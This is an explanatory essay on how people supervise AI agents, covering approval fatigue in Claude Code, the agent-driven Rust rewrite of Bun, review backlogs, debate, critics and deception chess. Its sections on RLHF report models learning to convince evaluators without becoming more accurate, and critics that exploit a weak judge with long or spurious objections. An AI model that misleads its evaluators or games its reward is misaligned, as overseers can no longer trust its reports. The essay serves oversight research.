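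### Approving and interrupting coding agents

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action in advance. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

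That figure doesn't establish fatigue by itself, since most requests are probably safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two users each approve 97 per cent of the total. A careful user might refuse the 10 dangerous requests and 20 others, while an inattentive user who refuses 30 at random will stop, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic also studied how supervision changes with experience, and The Greek Courier reprints the work in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But it also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

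Experienced users therefore seem to rely less on approving each step and more on watching and stepping in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupted more when something seemed unusual. Part of the rise in interruptions may be simply because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while users who approve each step can refuse. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

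Neither figure measures whether people stopped the right actions. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, the agent no longer asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though the company was testing its own product.

The median turn is still only 45 seconds, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, and about one turn in a thousand exceeds 45 minutes. If a user needs a minute to respond to a 45-second turn, fan-out is 0.75/1 + 1 = 1.75 agents.

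### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig but wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that were causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days while he supervised. He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code. At the peak, 64 agents were together writing about 1,300 lines a minute.

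Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any of the new code:

1. He chose a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour, and did it all at once instead of in stages.
2. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He read both documents.
3. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
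4. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.

Bun's existing tests were the main check on the new version. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run on it unchanged. On each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures, they made more than a million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on every system and he had confirmed that the tests had really run.

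Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output for signs of trouble. When he found a problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that affected the shared files, so he banned those commands. Before merging, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. He also compared much of the code himself, though he doesn't say exactly how much.

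Sumner supervised workflows, never more than four at a time. Supervising 64 agents individually would have left him less than a minute an hour for each. Four is close to the three to five agents in the worked example, so his case doesn't contradict the fan-out formula. But it suggests that one person can supervise far more agents if other agents and tests do the routine checking.

The new version introduced 19 known regressions, or faults the old one didn't have, and the team has fixed them all. Sumner estimates the same job would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model before its release, so he isn't a neutral source. But Willison (2026) found the names of Bun's Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version is in everyday use.

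The job was unusually easy to check because the old program defined the right behaviour and the tests already existed, neither of which is true when a team builds a new feature.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary development work at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

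Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
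| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew, to about 310 pull requests for every 100 before. The number with no human review therefore rose from about 11 to about 99 (310 × 0.32), while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65. Reviewers did more work in total but could not keep up with the agents.

The usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and none of these measures captures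 undiscovered faults or code that has become harder to maintain.

He and colleagues also call their results an upper bound, not an industry average. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. AI use may not have caused the whole increase. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, they attribute a gain of about 1.46 times to AI use, but caution that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

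In open-source projects, too, much AI-assisted work goes without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI with human-only work, and found that people closed most of the joint ones without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human colleagues reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from people running fleets of agents. The people who later ran fleets already had a review rate of only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole gap.

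### Where to spend limited checking time

When nobody can check everything, the most useful checks are those that prevent the most expected damage per minute:

value per minute = probability of error × cost of the error × chance that the check finds it / minutes needed.

Suppose a programmer has 35 minutes to check four changes made by her agents, and a check finds 80 per cent of errors. The costs in this invented example are in thousands of dollars.

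| Change | Probability of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Minutes to check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving customer records | 10% | 300 | 30 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Payment code | 4% | 500 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Settings page | 30% | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Help text | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 |

She should check the customer records and the payment code. This takes all 35 minutes and reduces the expected loss by 0.8 × (30 + 20) = 40. If she started with the changes most likely to contain an error, she would check the settings page, the help text and the customer records. That would leave too little time for the payment code and reduce the expected loss by only about 27.

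The calculation requires an estimate of how often the agents go wrong at each kind of task, which people seldom know in advance. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a method, TRD-UCB, that learns where human judgements are most useful while collecting them. It is designed to estimate an average for each of many tasks, such as the average answer to each question in a survey. An AI predicts every answer, and a limited number of human answers correct the predictions.

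The number of human answers a task needs depends on its *rectification difficulty*, A. This is the variance that remains in the human answers after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With w for the task's importance and c for the cost of one human answer, the best number of answers is proportional to

√(w × A / c).

The square root appears because each additional answer to the same question adds less than the one before. Suppose two equally important questions have difficulties of 0.04 and 0.16, and there is money for 300 answers at the same price. The square roots of the difficulties are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first question should get 100 answers and the second 200. The squared errors then add up to 0.04/100 + 0.16/200 = 0.0012, about 10 per cent less than with 150 answers each.

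Because the difficulties are unknown at first, TRD-UCB updates its estimates as answers come in. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate so that it doesn't neglect a task just because a few early answers made the task look easy. It requests the next answer where doing so should reduce the error most for its cost.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, whose answers a language model had tried to predict. The method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers on the artificial data, but only up to 4.5 per cent fewer on the survey. One reason for the small reduction is that the survey questions' difficulties ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question needed only about three times as many answers as the easiest.

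The method assumes that human answers are right on average, that the cases people judge resemble the ones the AI handles alone, and that somebody has set the importance of each task. It could help a company estimate how often each agent's work is faulty, but it doesn't identify which individual changes to inspect. It could also lead to too few checks on agents that fail rarely but disastrously. Without useful AI predictions, the results of an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time have a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that fails half the time. People using the method would check the second agent five times as often, unless the importance weights reflected how much worse the first agent's failures are.

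### When several checkers share a mistake

Adding AI reviewers is cheaper than adding people, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they may miss the same faults. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same faults, the probability is 0.1, the same as for one checker.

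Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. If they behave as one checker on a share s of the faults and independently on the rest, then

P(all three miss) = s × 0.1 + (1 − s) × 0.001.

| Share of faults on which the copies behave as one | All three miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even at 20 per cent, the three checkers together miss about 21 times as many faults as three independent checkers would. A supervisor who treats their approvals as independent makes the same mistake as the radiologists who treated a program's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

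Sumner's reviewing agents caught real faults, including code that would have freed the same memory twice. But the 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code performed an action inside a check, and the released Rust program left out both the check and the action. The writer and the reviewers could easily share such a mistake if they were copies of one model. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers keeps them from repeating its argument, but it doesn't remove blind spots that come from their training.

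The 19 regressions don't show how strongly the reviewers' errors were related, because Sumner doesn't report how many faults one reviewer caught and the other missed. Using a different company's model may help only partly, since Shi and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini make some of the same mistakes. A team could measure the overlap by planting known faults. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the faults and their errors are independent, about 1 per cent will get past both. The second reviewer adds almost nothing if nearly 10 per cent get past both.

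## Judging advice from a system that knows more

A programmer who inspects an agent's code could usually have written it herself, given more time. Supervision is harder when the supervisor could not have produced the answer, as when a patient has to choose between two specialists' treatment plans. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiments, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did much better than the model alone and much better than they did unaided. But those people could catch some of the model's mistakes from their own knowledge, which becomes less likely the more the model's abilities exceed theirs.

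### When checking is easier than finding

A supervisor may be able to check an answer she could not have found. Suppose an engine reports that White can force checkmate in three moves. With thirty legal moves at each turn, finding the mate could mean searching 30⁵ = 24.3 million sequences. If the engine also gives White's answer to every reply, a person only has to check the 30 × 30 = 900 lines created by Black's choices. Refuting a bad move is easier still, because one good reply is enough. A weak player may not notice that a move loses the queen, but will see it at once when somebody points out the capture.

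Some checks need even less skill from the supervisor. A test suite runs the same way whoever wrote the code, and a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The supervisor then has to judge the check instead of the answer, deciding whether the tests cover the behaviour she cares about or whether the formal statement is the theorem she had in mind. For example, the translated version of Bun passed all its tests but still had 19 new faults.

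Long-term plans are hard to check because their results may take years to arrive and nobody can carry out two rival plans in the same circumstances to compare them. Judgements of quality are also hard to check, because deciding whether a research question is worth asking takes much the same knowledge as thinking of a good one.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines cases where AI models solve science problems correctly but by a shortcut. For example, a model might find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is sound, so looking for wrong steps doesn't reveal the shortcut. Only about 42 per cent of the solutions that a step-by-step checker flagged contained a real shortcut. AI judges that looked for shortcuts directly did better, but they missed them on problems beyond their own ability.

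### Deception chess

Chess players on the forum LessWrong tried to test whether a weak player can use strong advisers without knowing which ones to trust. A user called Zane proposed the test in "Lying to chess players for alignment", dated 25 October 2023, to model a future in which people ask AI systems for help with AI safety but can't tell whether the systems are honest.

The player has three advisers who are all much better at chess. One wants the player to win, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. All three discuss each move with the player, who makes the final choice. The advisers may not use engines, because they are supposed to explain their own reasoning. The opponent should be strong enough to beat the player but weak enough to lose to the advisers.

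Zane, who was the honest adviser, describes the first game in *Deception Chess*. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers 1500 to 1600, and the opponent, a chess program, perhaps 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, Alex alone would score about 9 points in 100 games against that program, and an adviser would score about 85.

Alex won in about two and a half hours, but he misjudged his advisers. Afterwards he thought it 70 per cent likely that one of the liars, who posts as aphyer, was the honest one. He said he had focused on judging the moves, not testing the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong sign and avoided positions that looked risky. The advisers often suggested good moves that he would not have considered, and he found it much easier to compare their suggestions than to think of a move himself.

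The liars' accounts make the win less reassuring. Aphyer had planned to build trust with mostly honest advice and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could. He thought he could probably have ruined Alex's position if the program had lasted another 15 moves.

Aphyer also helped Alex by accident. At move 21, Zane favoured an active queen move to d5. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the danger was real and the quieter move was better. At move 30, Zane recommended a pawn advance that he expected to win simply, but Alex refused it because it looked like a sacrifice. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid sound moves that look suspicious, though he knew that being less than fully truthful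 for someone's benefit is risky.

Max, who lost the second game, was new to chess and had advisers rated about 1900. At move 22, one of the liars urged him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short, and Max took the rook and lost his queen. By the end he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, but he hadn't realised that there were two liars.

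Max could not follow variations more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his moves were better. He might have convinced a stronger player by going through the variations.

Zane later wrote that he organised only two games. One win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The games also differed in the player's strength, the advisers' lead and the opponent, and Max sometimes misunderstood chess notation. Neither player played a comparison game with only honest advisers. The accounts are therefore most useful for showing how deception might work, and they give almost no evidence of how often it would succeed.

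In November 2023, Richard Willis posted a simpler version, *AI debate*, which asked readers to judge a written argument between two imaginary chess AIs. A reader could take part in minutes, without coordinating with four other people. However, Willis wrote the argument himself, so the exercise tested one person's skill at arguing both sides.

### When approval and correctness come apart

The liars in deception chess mislead on purpose, but a language model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, because developers train models partly on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that if the questioner is always right about the training questions, a model that tells the truth and a model that tells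 people what they already believe will get the same ratings. If the questioner is sometimes wrong, the model that tells people what they already believe will get higher ratings.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and raters approve 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. It gets 54 + 12 = 66 approvals. If training only makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve half of them, the total rises to 54 + 20 = 74. The developer sees an improvement although the model is no more accurate.

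Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where human evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems. Someone with a day to test a program would accept fewer faulty ones, but people who rate thousands of answers rarely have that long.

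In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later followed the process during training. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and win the approval of a weaker AI judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure accuracy separately. Approval kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Without the correct answers, a developer could not have known when to stop. The experiment is only an analogy for human raters, because the judge was a model that never changed during training, whereas people might notice a trick after seeing it many times.

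### Two models argue and a person decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for a less capable judge to supervise AI systems. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the honest side would tend to win. Most experiments follow these steps:

1. Researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to a copy of the same language model.
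2. Both copies write an opening argument at the same time.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and responds, usually until there have been three rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.

The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. Researchers assign the model the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 per cent.

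Three studies tested both methods on people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical views.

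Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about little-known science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no text that the judges didn't also have.

| Study | Before or without advice → with one consultant | Before or without advice → with debate |
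|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In earlier research, people who had the story in front of them scored 89 per cent, and Khan and colleagues' judges did almost as well. But these judges lacked only information, and the verified quotations gave them the most useful parts of it. A judge who can't follow a mathematical argument would gain less from accurate quotations.

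Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested other kinds of disadvantage on nine tasks, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat a judge answering without help only where the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic. They also point out that consultancy is easy to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

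The two later human studies are therefore the better test, and their gains were smaller than the 28 points in the story experiment. Judges in Carro and colleagues' study improved by 16 points, but they started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished less than 8 points above it. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the final 9-point difference between the methods could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that reading a debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that debate works better than a single adviser.

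In Rahman and colleagues' larger study, judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49 per cent of the time when their single adviser, the consultant, argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

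Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always claiming to be 50 per cent sure would score 0.25, so a supervisor would have done better to ignore the judges' confidence after consultancy.

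Carro and colleagues found that people's most confident judgements after a debate were also their most accurate. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. Grouping judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not measurably improve accuracy.

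After a debate, the person still has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim and whether a reply answers the objection or only seems to. Debate fails if the judge can't follow the decisive point, as happened to Max at the chessboard, or if neither assigned answer is right. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so they may share a false belief, and the copy arguing for the truth may then not know the best evidence for it.

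In practice, nobody would deliberately tell an AI adviser to argue for the wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues (2024) also let the model choose which answer to defend. When the model argued alone, the AI judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

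### A critic points out faults

A *critic* is a model that looks for faults in an answer. It can work on a whole program or report, whereas most debate experiments need two short rival answers. A programmer would use one like this:

1. One model writes the code.
2. The critic reads it and lists possible faults, with a reason for each.
3. The programmer checks every item, for instance by running the code on an input that should make it fail.
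4. She has the confirmed faults corrected and decides whether to accept the rest.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that models trained as critics caught bugs in real-world data. It argues that the typical person can no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without such help.

The benefit of the critic depends on how many new faults the programmer confirms and how much time she spends on false alarms. Suppose a program has 200 functions, 20 of them faulty, and she finds 8 of the faults on her own. The critic flags 14 of the 20 faulty functions and 18 of the 180 sound ones. She already knew about 6 of those 14 faults. If she confirms 6 of the 8 new ones, she will have found 14 faults instead of 8. At five minutes each, the 18 false alarms take her an hour and a half.

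Suppose a better model writes the next program and only 5 of the 200 functions are faulty. If the critic hasn't improved, it will flag 3 or 4 of these and 19 or 20 sound ones. The share of its warnings that are real falls from 44 to about 15 per cent, so the programmer has more reason to stop reading them. As the model improves, the critic therefore has to raise fewer false alarms as well as miss fewer faults.

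Critics can disagree widely about what counts as a fault. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, three AI judges looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 per cent, mostly the same ones, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46 per cent because it interpreted the instructions as allowing it to flag more. A person who used only one of these judges could not easily tell whether it was too strict or the others were too lenient.

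A developer can also use a critic while training a model. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two roles. It earned a reward as the solver when the weaker judge accepted its solution, and as the critic when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without one. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

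The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms kept getting longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

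A person who uses a critic has to decide whether each reported fault is real and whether it matters. The person can do this most easily when the critic supplies something to run or look up, such as an input that crashes the program. The method fails if the critic shares the writer's blind spots, or if the person can neither confirm a warning nor safely dismiss it. People can also search less when the critic lists no faults, as radiologists did when a program left a cancer unmarked.

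### Can the aids keep pace with stronger models?

The main reason for optimism is that these aids draw on the ability of the models they supervise. A model that gets better at writing subtle errors may also get better at finding them. Khan and colleagues tested this by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. Judges became less accurate when they heard a more persuasive consultant, who argued without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, although the effect was smaller.

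Extra rounds may compensate for a less capable judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further in the 2026 study, the solver learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Irving and colleagues, and others after them, also provided theoretical support by proving that, under idealised conditions, a judge with limited computing power can settle very complex questions by watching two opponents and checking only a small part of their argument.

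The first objection to having people judge debates between AI models is that people's abilities stay roughly the same while the models improve. An honest debater can break a hard argument into smaller steps, but the steps must be simple enough for the judge to check and few enough to read. An opponent may also be able to build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater knows it is wrong but can't locate the error.

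The experiments suggest that debate has limits. In the 2024 study, debate had a small advantage outside the hidden-text tasks when the judge was weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results, but they call this interpretation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

Most of the debaters in these human experiments were also instructed to argue, not trained at length to win. Training reinforces whatever works on the judge, so exploiting a weakness that affects one debate in a hundred could become the debaters' standard method. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Nobody has yet tested debaters trained for a long time against human judges.

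That test is expensive to run, and using people as judges in training would be expensive too, because training needs enormous numbers of verdicts. Developers would probably use AI models for most of them instead, but Carro and colleagues found such judges unreliable. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent accuracy after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. All three smaller models they tested became less accurate, one by 25 percentage points.

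The two sides disagree mainly about how many important questions are like the checkmate in three moves, where a stronger adviser can show an answer that a weaker person can verify. On such questions, more capable debaters and critics should help, because they can find the decisive argument and present it. On long-term plans and judgements of quality, the person may have nothing to verify and may choose whichever side sounds better. Experiments have mostly used questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to score the judges, so the results provide much less evidence about long-term plans and judgements of quality.

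## How the human contribution changes as machines improve

Chess players have worked for years with machines far stronger than themselves. In *correspondence chess*, opponents send each other moves through a server and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so players can spend those days supervising them. If people can still add something to a very strong engine, their contribution should be visible in these games.

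### What a world champion still did

The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes the work he still had to do himself when using engines. Much of it was research before a game started. He searched databases for his opponents' earlier games and prepared moves that the engines of the time undervalued.

Edwards prepared a bishop move for move 12 of his 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov. A shallow computer search suggested that the move lost a piece, but four moves later White had a winning bishop sacrifice. Edwards calls the move human-inspired and computer-confirmed.

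He says such wins became much harder once engines with neural networks took over. His example from the championship is a long-range plan against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening that Osipov had handled inaccurately before and that led to a fixed pawn structure, which gave White time to rearrange his pieces. He wanted to induce Black to advance a queenside pawn step by step to b3. White could then double his rooks on the other side of the board and break through.

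The pawn reached b5 at move 71. Edwards believed he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. He tried another way, and the game ended in a draw at move 119. The game shows a person setting a goal further ahead than the engines could calculate and making progress towards it, but it doesn't show that the plan would have won.

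Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Decades earlier, Hans Berliner had finished the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In the thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, members of the US Chess forum noted how even the 32nd final was, with nobody except the last-placed player winning or losing more than two games.

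The 34th final, which began in December 2024, has been even closer. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, told the federation in August that 54 per cent of its games had finished, all of them drawn. The next final should have 17 players, and a final of that size has 136 games, so 54 per cent would be about 73. Even 73 draws out of 73 would be compatible with a true rate of decisive games of up to 4 per cent. The unfinished games may also differ from the finished ones, because players go on longer when one of them still hopes to win.

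### Scoring some draws above others

With so many draws, tournaments struggle to separate the players at all. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at about 98 per cent in many correspondence events. He describes a test of a tiebreak system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, which counts the pieces left on the board when a game is drawn. Readers' comments under the article, including one by Rutar, give the points:

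| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Win | 5–0 |
| Draw with one side ahead in material | 3–1 |
| Draw with equal material | 2–2 |

Suppose two players each draw all 12 of their games. The first is ahead in three and level in nine, and scores 3 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 27 points. The second is ahead in one, behind in one and level in ten, and scores 24. Under ordinary scoring they would be tied.

One reader objected that the side with more material does not always have better winning chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar instead expects less dull play. Since White moves first and should get the 3–1 draw more often, a level draw becomes a small success for Black, and White has a reason to avoid lifeless openings.

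The test tournament began in November 2025 with 13 strong players and 78 games, and Nickel expected the first results to take months. Finer scoring would reveal differences between players that ordinary draws hide. But a player could gain points by adjusting an engine to keep extra material, so a higher score would not necessarily reflect better human judgement.

### What the draws leave open

Players disagree about what the person still adds. Some think the person now adds nothing. One of Nickel's readers argued that correspondence chess is just computers playing each other, which engine tournaments already do without people. Others think the person still helps but that the help doesn't show when the game is drawn, as Edwards's game against Osipov suggests. A member of the US Chess forum argued that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can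 improve with the extra time. A third group thinks the person does help, but that an engine with enough extra computing power would find the same moves.

The results in the 34th final fit all three views. Each side in every game has a person and an engine, so a draw shows only that the two teams were about equal. A draw would happen if neither person contributed anything or if both contributed equally.

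Comparing an engine alone with the same engine assisted by a person, given equal hardware and time, would settle the question. Running the engine alone on faster hardware as well would test the third view.

| Match | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Engine with an expert against the same engine alone, equal hardware | Whether the expert adds anything |
| Engine with a novice against the same engine alone, equal hardware | Whether merely operating the engine adds anything |
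| Engine with an expert against the same engine alone, on faster hardware | How much computing replaces the expert |

Nobody appears to have published such a match at correspondence speed with current engines. The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 mixed people and engines on unequal hardware, and the engines were much weaker than today's.

The match would also need many games. If 98 per cent of games are drawn and the person's side wins the rest, it scores 51 per cent, an advantage of only 7 rating points. Six wins and no losses would be fairly convincing, since two equal sides would produce a result that lopsided only once in 32 tries. But if only one game in fifty is decisive, six wins would take about 300 games.

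More games would end in a win if they started from unbalanced positions, in which one side has an advantage. The two opponents play each position twice, once from each side. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare programs, with 74 openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen.

Their work also gives a reason to doubt that engines are flawless. They tested AlphaZero on puzzles that people had collected or composed to defeat engines, and it solved about 12 per cent of one set and 4 per cent of another. People can solve most such puzzles. When the researchers let AlphaZero practise from the same starting positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 76 and 96 per cent respectively. Training therefore removed most of the human advantage on these puzzles. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, so the results are little help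 in estimating how often a correspondence player would notice something the engine missed.

### Programs that choose among programs

Zahavy and colleagues also gave a program a job like the 3-Hirn coordinator's. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero within one neural network. They rewarded all ten for winning and nine of them also for reaching different positions from the rest, so the ten tended to play different openings and pawn structures.

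To solve a puzzle, all ten players search the position, and a rule uses the results to pick one player. The simplest rule picks the player with the highest evaluation. A more cautious rule first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each evaluation. Suppose one player evaluates its move at 0.60 with a margin of 0.15, and another evaluates a different move at 0.55 with a margin of 0.05. The simple rule picks the first player, but the cautious rule picks the second, because its adjusted evaluation is 0.50 and the first player's is 0.45.

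With a very large search, the team solved about 9 per cent more puzzles than its first player on one of five sets, but less than 2 per cent more on the others. An oracle would have solved considerably more, because often a player had found the right move but the rule did not select it. Rules that picked a player before the search did no better than always using the first player.

The team played matches against ordinary AlphaZero at about a tenth of a second per move. The selector chose one player for each opening based on how all ten had scored from that opening in other games.

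| Who plays the game | Score against AlphaZero | Rating advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The team's first player, always | 54.3% | 30 |
| The player chosen by the best rule | 57.2% | 50 |
| The player chosen by an oracle | 58.6% | 60 |

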